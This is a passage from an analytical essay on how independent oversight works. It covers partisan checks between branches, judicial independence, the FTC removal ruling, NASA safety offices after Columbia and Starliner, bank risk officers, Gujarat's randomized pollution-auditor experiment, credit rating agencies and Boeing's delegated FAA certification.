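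### When one party controls both branches

Vermeule also thinks Madison's own argument fails, because nothing in it ensures that officials will pursue their institution's interests instead of their own or their party's. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes develop this objection in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). A senator from the president's party shares the president's policies and voters, and usually gains when the president succeeds. Levinson and Pildes conclude that the branches compete strongly when different parties control them and weakly when one party controls both.

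David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied major American laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency.

The evidence on investigations is more mixed. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress launched about as many high-profile investigations of the executive when one party controlled both branches as under divided control. Parker and Dull's *Divided We Quarrel* (2009) used a larger set of investigations and found that they were more frequent and more intensive under divided control, though the pattern varied by party and period. Levinson and Pildes expect the effect to be larger when parties are more unified. That may be why Mayhew found little difference, since his data come mostly from decades when parties were less unified.

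Partisan checks can limit a president, but they don't distinguish well between lawful and unlawful policies. An opposing party has reason to block both, and the president's own party has reason to let both through. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) treats this as a breakdown of Madison's scheme, in which members of Congress would defend its powers against a president of either party. Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract posted on the Election Law Blog, extends the point to other forms of government. He adds that the voting method also matters because it affects the party system and who wins.

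### Independence on paper and in practice

Judges with permanent tenure have less reason than senators to please a party. But a legal guarantee of tenure gives them only what Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority, which a government may ignore.

Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, reasoned that investors will trust a government's promises more if a court can hold the government to them. To test this, they measured the independence of each country's highest court in law and in practice. The legal indicator covers the judges' formal protections, such as their length of term and protection from removal. For independence in practice, they looked at what happened to the judges, including how long they served, whether anyone removed them early and whether their pay kept its value. Across 57 countries, legal independence had no effect on growth in income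 per person, while independence in practice had a positive effect.

Feld and Voigt found the same link between practical independence and growth when they extended the sample to 73 countries. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (2014) confirms both results with newer data and finds that the effect of practical independence depends on a country's other institutions. It updates the original indicators, which had drawn criticism, so it is not a fully independent test. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a government may find it easier to respect its judges when the economy is doing well. The findings fit Madison's complaint about parchment barriers, but growth is a very indirect measure of whether courts restrain anyone.

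Some legal rules may still matter. In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), Melton and Ginsburg found that the constitutional protections associated with judicial independence in practice were the rules on how judges are selected and removed.

### The power to fire regulators

The same issue arises with regulators. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair business practices. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. The law let the president fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving any such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay.

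In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, holding that Congress could protect the members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court also reasoned that an official cannot be relied on to stand up to someone who can fire them at will. Jefferson had described a similar problem in Virginia.

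In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that because the Constitution gives this power to the president, he must be able to fire at will the people who exercise it. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor* but left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is different. In a separate 5–4 ruling, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continues, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered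 independent* (2026) reports.

Roberts argues that voters can hold a president accountable but not a commissioner. Hamilton warned in *Federalist* No. 70 that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others. A president who cannot fire an official can disown that official's bad decisions, and voters will not know whom to blame. Roberts adds that independence from the president does not take an agency out of politics. He quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it.

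In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepts that accountability is valuable but argues that it competes with stability and impartiality. The president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could fire commissioners who neglected their duties, and the agency's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. She argues that a president who can fire regulators at will can use them to reward allies and punish enemies. He can also get around the limit on how many commissioners may come from one party by firing the other party's members. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

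I think much depends on whom an agency restrains.

The FTC mainly restrains companies, so making the president answerable for it does not by itself put him in charge of his own limits, although he may have friends and enemies among those companies. The Merit Systems Protection Board is a harder case for the majority because it hears appeals from civil servants dismissed by the president's own departments, and a president who can fire its members at will comes close to judging his own case. The dissent lists the board among the agencies the ruling is likely to affect.

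The old protection may have been weaker than it looked. Vermeule cites evidence that presidents usually controlled policy at "independent" agencies by the end of their first term, partly by appointing people whose views they could predict. If so, the ruling matters most early in a presidency, or when a president wants a particular decision quickly.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that the president now also controls these agencies' broad powers to write rules and decide cases. Congress may have granted those powers only because it believed that the agencies' leaders would be independent. Gorsuch quotes Madison's warning in Federalist No. 47 about gathering all powers in the same hands. He wants the courts to return the agencies' powers to Congress and the judiciary, because Congress would struggle to take them back itself. Congress gave them away by simple majority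 but would need two-thirds of both chambers to recover them from a president who wants to keep them.

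## What makes a safety office independent of the programme it checks?

Judges in Virginia in the 1780s could hardly resist a legislature that controlled their pay. Two centuries later, safety staff at NASA, the US space agency, had a similar problem because most of their funding came from the space shuttle programme they were checking.

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, damaging its heat shield. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

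### Who paid the safety staff

NASA had reorganised its safety work after earlier disasters without changing who paid for it. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding stayed tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters but gave its head no direct authority over safety work elsewhere. In 1990 Congress's auditors called for central funding of safety staff, but NASA still had not introduced it when Columbia was lost.

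By then the shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget affected how much checking it received. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety matters. He ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

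The lack of money also left the safety staff less informed, because they could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always knew more. The Board found that they were largely silent in the meetings about Columbia's damaged wing. Paying them from another budget would have made it safer for them to object, but they also needed engineers and laboratories to determine whether an objection was justified.

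### How foam became a maintenance problem

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs and technical requirements, and granted waivers to those requirements. It kept a list of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them, about three quarters, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a component, so the total partly reflects how hard it is to build a spacecraft with a backup for everything. More than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, which is harder to excuse.

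The shuttle's design requirements ruled out debris that could endanger the crew. But foam came off the tank on many flights, and the shuttles kept landing safely. Each safe landing made the next foam strike look a little more normal. Over 22 years, managers came to see the strikes as something to repair between missions, without anyone having to rewrite the requirement.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank that later shed foam onto Columbia hit one of the shuttle's booster rockets. At the readiness review for the next mission, managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That mission went well, and nobody mentioned the October strike at Columbia's review. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the mission management team looked up the argument for continuing to fly and called it "lousy" in an email.

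NASA's records also hid the trend, because its problem database included only the foam strikes that someone had declared an "in-flight anomaly". A programme that can decide what counts as an anomaly can appear to stay within its limits when it hasn't, just as a sales team can make a builder appear to be within a credit limit by leaving uninvoiced timber out of the balance.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers refused, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the managers should instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe, as in any dangerous operation. The engineers relied on a computer model, although the foam that hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was built for. The people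 running the model had recently taken over the work from a more experienced group, and no safety official stepped in. The engineers' findings took 40 minutes to present at one meeting but got three minutes at the next, where the managers could act on them.

### A separate owner for the rules

Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board's main remedy was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would write the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also run the hazard-reporting system, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

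The October 2002 strike shows how these powers depend on one another. The authority would have decided whether the strike was an anomaly, and if it was, the programme would have needed an explanation or a waiver before the next launch. The programme manager could have argued for a waiver but not signed it. The authority could also have tested whether foam could break the wing panels, as the Board did after the accident. Since a delay would not have counted against the authority, it could have waited for the results.

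If the authority had controlled only waivers, it could have done nothing about a problem that the programme had classified as routine. Even with all its powers, it might have failed. Its engineers would probably have come from NASA, where most people thought foam was harmless, and they could have signed the waiver in good faith.

The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct control over the shuttle programme's safety staff. But it did not want to leave safety to that office alone. It admired Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, for making safety the job of the engineers responsible for the technical requirements. Engineers need to understand the machine to write its requirements, so this is one way to make the party that sets the limits both independent and well informed.

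### The Navy's record

The Navy's other model programme, SUBSAFE, exists to stop submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy restricted a submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed an independent recertification.

The manager of a submarine programme cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement alone. Both the organisation that owns the technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance must agree. The Board found that the two organisations rarely granted waivers, that the requirements were clear and achievable, and that SUBSAFE was fairly well protected from budget pressure. NASA's requirements were also clear, but easier to waive.

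The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine; the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified. Naval Reactors had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident when the Board wrote its report. The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The Board said it had helped cut the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

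These records are impressive, but they do not show how much of the success came from separating powers. The Board chose these organisations because they had done well, and didn't look for any with the same structure and a poor record. The Air Force and commercial companies may also have flown different rockets with different payloads. The Navy programmes did other things that could explain their safety. They trained people on past accidents, and Naval Reactors encouraged dissent and kept each director for at least eight years.

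SUBSAFE also has an easier job than a shuttle authority would have had. Keeping water out of a submarine is a narrow aim that the Navy can turn into exact requirements for pipes, valves and welds. A submarine that fails an inspection can stay in port or in shallow water. The shuttle had thousands of critical parts, and every launch exposed the crew to most of the risks at once.

### NASA's second attempt

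By 2005 NASA had set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to make decisions in their own fields. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that year, then moved the authority into the engineering departments of the field centres, with parallel lines of authority for safety and for crew health. A programme manager who disagreed with a technical authority could take the dispute up the chain as far as the administrator. The move brought the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but the centres relied on the programmes for much of their work.

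NASA then began to buy flights on spacecraft it did not own. In 2014 it gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It wanted two companies so that flights could continue if one of them had to stop. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried astronauts in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could not move forward until some of them were working again. The two astronauts had planned to stay about a week, but they came home more than nine months later in a SpaceX capsule.

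The investigation of the flight that NASA released in February 2026 identified three root causes, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. NASA had been too hands-off to learn enough about the spacecraft, Boeing had let the thrusters operate outside the conditions they were qualified for, and NASA's Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful companies. NASA knew before the flight that the thrusters might overheat and accepted the risk without resolving the problem.

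Wanting a second company was reasonable, since a spare spacecraft also protects astronauts, but it gave the programme a strong interest in seeing Starliner fly. In a letter reported by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The programme was also within six months of a scheduled launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight.

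Some people at the meetings about how to bring the astronauts home felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing 21 years earlier had also had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

The programme also kept control of the investigation at first. NASA's most serious accident category, "Type A mishap", includes accidents that cost $2 million or more. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the problems with Starliner cost about $200 million. Yet NASA did not declare a mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme investigated itself. Isaacman called that "inconsistent with NASA safety culture", as Wattles reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight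 a 'Type A mishap'*.

NASA took 21 months to classify a Starliner flight as a serious mishap, its inspector general found in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which puts some of the blame on ambiguous rules. Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire, said in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that declaring a mishap would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. The Columbia board had wanted an independent body to decide what counted as an anomaly, and the delay is a good argument for that part of its plan.

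More independence would have solved only part of this problem. Isaacman wrote that NASA's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft confidently. The inspector general found that NASA had not even used its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight-simulator data. An official with full power to refuse the launch might still have approved it because they lacked the evidence to judge it, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

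NASA did overrule Starliner's advocates on the most important decision, and the capsule returned without a crew. On the way down another thruster failed, leaving only one to control its rotation around one axis. If that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

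Six days after NASA released the investigation, the safety panel published its annual report, which named technical authority as one of the agency's main challenges. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel said a technical authority needs to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, apply the same standards to every programme, have enough resources and keep the support of the agency's leaders. The panel worried about NASA's ability to maintain oversight while staff were leaving, leaders were changing and budgets were uncertain.

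### Evidence from banks

Investigators study organisations like NASA after something has gone wrong, and cite organisations like Naval Reactors as models because little has gone wrong there. Banks allow a fairer comparison because many of them faced the same financial crisis in 2007 and 2008 with risk offices of different strengths. A bank's risk office tries to keep traders and lenders from taking risks that could make the bank fail.

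*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) presents an index of how strong and independent risk management offices were at US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. The index includes whether the chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. For a 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies.

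Companies that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower *tail risk* during it. Tail risk is measured by how much a company's shares lose on its worst trading days. These companies had also entered the crisis with less exposure to private-label mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by home loans without a government-linked guarantee. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

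Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous investments, so the risk office might be a sign of caution and not its cause. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli follow each company over time, which removes any differences between companies that stay constant. They also adjust for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and for the possibility that changes in risk lead a company to change its controls. The link between powerful risk officers and less dangerous investments remains after these adjustments.

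This makes a causal effect more plausible but does not establish it. A new chief executive who wanted a safer bank might promote the risk officer and sell the mortgage bonds in the same year, and the risk office would wrongly get credit for the sale. The index also mixes the risk office's strength with its independence. A well-paid risk officer has the status to stand up to a head of trading, but may have less reason to if much of that pay depends on the bank's profits.

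A more formal step, setting up a risk committee of the board, seems to do less. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that it does not reduce a bank's risk on average, as their theory predicts. A well-functioning committee can be valuable to a bank without making it less risky, for example by helping it take the risks it intends to take. Many large and complex banks already had such a committee before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required one.

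The two findings are compatible, because a committee of directors is different from a senior executive with staff who follow the bank's positions every day. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that performance improved at those whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which set out how much risk the company is willing to take. This suggests that what a board does about limits may matter, as well as whether it has a committee for them.

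### Three lines and nobody in charge

Many banks and other large companies organise these jobs using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors popularised in 2013 as the "three lines of defence". The first line is operating staff, such as traders and lenders, who manage the risks they take. The second is the risk and compliance offices, which set or interpret limits and monitor whether operating staff keep to them. The third is internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board. In the building-materials company, the sales team would judge whether a builder could pay, the credit office would set and monitor the cap, and an auditor would later check whether the credit office had applied it.

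The model is attractive because a mistake has to get past several people. If each of the three lines misses 10% of bad orders and their mistakes are independent, only one bad order in 1,000 gets past all three. But the people in each line have a reason to relax, because they expect the other lines to catch what they miss. If all three lines become careless enough to miss half of the bad orders, 12.5% get through, compared with 10% for a single careful line.

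Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made a similar criticism in 2013, after a series of banking scandals. It concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Responsibility was also unclear at NASA. The Columbia board found that no one person or office in the shuttle programme was responsible for assembling a complete picture of its risks. The safety panel complained that during Starliner's flight it was unclear for a long time who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide.

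Defenders can reply, with some justification, that banks had misused the model, which leaves operating staff responsible for the risks they take when it is properly applied. But a model that is easy to misuse needs something to stop people from shifting responsibility to one another. Britain responded by making individuals accountable. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks, including chief risk officers, have had written statements of their individual responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

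## Does it matter who picks and pays the inspector?

The records of NASA and the banks don't show how much depends on who pays the checker, because safe organisations differ from dangerous ones in many ways. Economists ran a better-controlled test in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let them change who chose and paid the auditors at about half of a group of factories.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

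Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollution in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports the readings to the state's pollution control board. When the experiment began, each factory picked and paid its own audit firm. Financial auditors usually work on similar terms, as do some of the evaluators that AI companies hire.

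Under the rules, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, at the prices factories paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Factories paid about $480 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200.

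The experiment lasted two years and included all 473 factories in two regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new scheme. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories, made surprise visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

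The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories too, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal standard.

For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and just 7% were over it. Only 19% of the colleges' readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Without the colleges' readings, the cluster just under the limit could have been explained by factories cleaning up just enough to comply, or by the government setting the limit at a level most of them could just meet.

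Under the new scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the standard. Some false reporting remained, as 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

### The same auditors under both schemes

Differences in honesty between the firms in each scheme don't explain these results. Some firms worked under both schemes at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new scheme than at factories that had hired them directly. Extra income doesn't explain this either. If better pay had made a firm more scrupulous in general, its reports on factories that hired it directly should have improved too.

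Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's readings with the colleges' readings, which accounts for real differences in pollution between factories. The result was in the same direction, but it is based on far fewer readings and could be due to chance.

A regulator may therefore be able to get honest reports from the auditors it already has. The experiment is less informative about the sincere misjudgements that psychologists found among auditors in the laboratory, because an auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false.

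The experiment also can't show which part of the scheme had the largest effect. Testing each part separately would have taken many more factories, and some parts probably depend on the others. A flat fee achieves little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover sampling. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

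Accuracy payments began a year after the scheme's other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at factories in the new scheme had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) when the payments began. There was no such jump at the other factories. This suggests that the payments made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time.

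### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

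The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. More honest auditing made factories respond to the limit the board enforced, which was much looser than the legal one. About three in ten factories filed no audit, although the board could close them for it.

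Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the cost estimate excludes some of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* explains that the auditors receive a fee set in advance. Factories still pay for the audits, but they can no longer offer more for a better report or switch auditors. Madison wanted something similar when he suggested tying legislators' pay to the price of wheat.

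J-PAL reports no evaluation of the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether the gains have lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that the gains might shrink, for example if the people who re-measure pollution began to collude with the auditors.

### Two teams in one rating agency

A company that sells bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to assess how safe they are. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the agencies also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts divided into slices, and the safest slice is paid first. The safety of that slice depends heavily on how likely the debts are to default together, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

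*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two teams at one of the three leading rating agencies. The ratings team worked with the banks that put the CDOs together, and had to win business as well as maintain standards. The surveillance team monitored CDOs after their sale and had less reason to please the banks. Both teams used the same model, but each made its own assumptions about the debts.

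Griffin and Tang compared the original rating reports for 355 CDOs with the first surveillance reports, which followed within 180 days. On average, the surveillance team assumed that the correlation between defaults was about 15% higher. It judged the debts' quality to be at least one grade worse in 37% of cases and at least one grade better in 10%.

The gaps also appeared in pools that were already complete or nearly so, and in CDOs from before the market deteriorated in 2007, so neither changes in the debts between the two reports nor a worsening market seems to fully explain them. Later events suggest that the surveillance team was closer to the truth, at least about correlation. The further its correlation estimate was above the ratings team's, the more likely the agency was to downgrade the CDO later. Its lower opinion of the debts' quality did not help predict downgrades.

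Griffin and Tang doubt that greater resources explain why the surveillance team did better, since the ratings analysts were commonly thought to have higher pay and more staff. But the surveillance team's work seems to have done little for investors. By the team's figures, about one CDO in five had a slice rated AAA, the top rating, that would have failed the agency's own AAA test. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored these warnings.

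Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which fits the idea that payment biases ratings. Investors may have a conflict of interest too, since an investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade.

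Choosing the agency matters too, and competition may make the problem worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies raised CDO ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, so a second rating gave little protection.

*Credit Rating Crisis* found instead that slices with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers shopped around for the highest rating. The difference may come from the samples, or from counting downgrades rather than defaults. But more than 80% of slices had two or three ratings, which left less room for shopping. The agencies also relied too much on statistical models that underestimated how many debts could fail at once, so even an honest agency using such a model would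 have given some bad ratings.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies aircraft designs and confirms that each new plane is safe to fly. It lets approved manufacturers do some of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of company employees makes findings and issues certificates for the FAA. Boeing pays these employees, but while they do this work they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. Boeing must not interfere with the work or give them conflicting duties.

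Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how the plane's software could act on a reading from just one of the two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights, a faulty reading led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

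The report, by the committee's majority staff, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the relationship between Boeing and the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the regulator, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

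After the crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees and required an expert review. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's members to consult.

For its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the expert panel analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions and conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them. Boeing could still punish members of the unit through their salaries or their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs).

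Some Boeing employees told an FAA-appointed panel they had not received an expected raise after raising safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing and the FAA had both overruled findings by employees in charge of certification. Other employees said managers treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them, CNN's *Boeing news* (2024) reports. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

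These accounts show how pressure could work, but not how often it changed a certification decision. Some people the panel interviewed said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them less candid. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### Taking the certificates back

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of problems with production quality. An airworthiness certificate, the last step in production, confirms that a particular plane is safe to operate. Boeing kept its general authority to act on the FAA's behalf, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed that authority for three years.

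From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025), and the agency compared what each side had found. After eight months of comparable results, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The agency still inspects and audits Boeing's production.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing before trusting it again. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing their work, and may become less careful now that the comparison has ended. Both sides could also have missed the same defects. And the test concerned whether Boeing had built its planes properly, so a properly built plane could pass even if its design was flawed, as the 737 MAX's was.

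### What insiders know

The main argument for letting companies certify their own products is that their employees know the products best. Outside inspectors also have limited time. The FAA says that letting Boeing issue the final certificates frees FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they can find problems earlier.

US aviation's safety record offers some support. Congress first allowed such work to be delegated in the 1920s, and deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Much else changed during those decades, so delegation may not have caused the decline, but it did not prevent a large improvement in safety.

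In Gujarat, outsiders could do the job well because measuring pollution is fairly standardised. The colleges could sample a factory's waste water without understanding its whole business, and the benefits seem to have exceeded the cost. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that random assignment may suit other audits less well. They suggest that financial auditors, who must first learn a client's books, should perhaps be assigned for longer than a year.

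But inside knowledge helps a regulator only if it reaches the regulator. In 2016, two years before the first 737 MAX crash, a Boeing employee had concerns about a problem with the plane that an outside inspector might not have noticed, but the FAA never received the warning.

The rating agency's surveillance team were also insiders, but they did not have to win business from the banks whose CDOs they checked. Boeing could likewise keep its certification staff close to its engineers while the FAA set the certification staff's pay and decided which of them to furlough. The FAA would then need to know enough about each employee's work to judge it, which would take up some of the inspectors' time that delegation is supposed to save. Surprise re-checks of a random sample, as in Gujarat, would help the FAA judge that work and would give Boeing less chance to prepare than alternating weeks did.

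## Should one agency both promote an industry and police it?

Until 1996, US law required the FAA to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. An agency with such a *dual mandate* has to help an industry grow while limiting what the industry's companies may do. Its officials can face a conflict even if they take no money from those companies, because a strict rule that prevents accidents may also slow the growth they have to promote.

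### Three break-ups

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), a book on how the design of regulators affects their performance, Carrigan points out that three break-ups of such agencies closely resemble one another.

The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing nuclear power and making it safe. Any new safety requirement could delay the reactors it wanted companies to build. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly complained that its safety rules were too weak to prevent a disaster. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The worst accident at a US commercial reactor happened after the split, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the old commission had approved the plant's construction.

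The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil. Critics argued that the MMS had been lax because strict regulation would have reduced production, and therefore revenue. About a month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary announced that he would break up the agency because its three missions conflicted. By October 2011 it had been split into three bodies, one each for revenue, leasing and safety.

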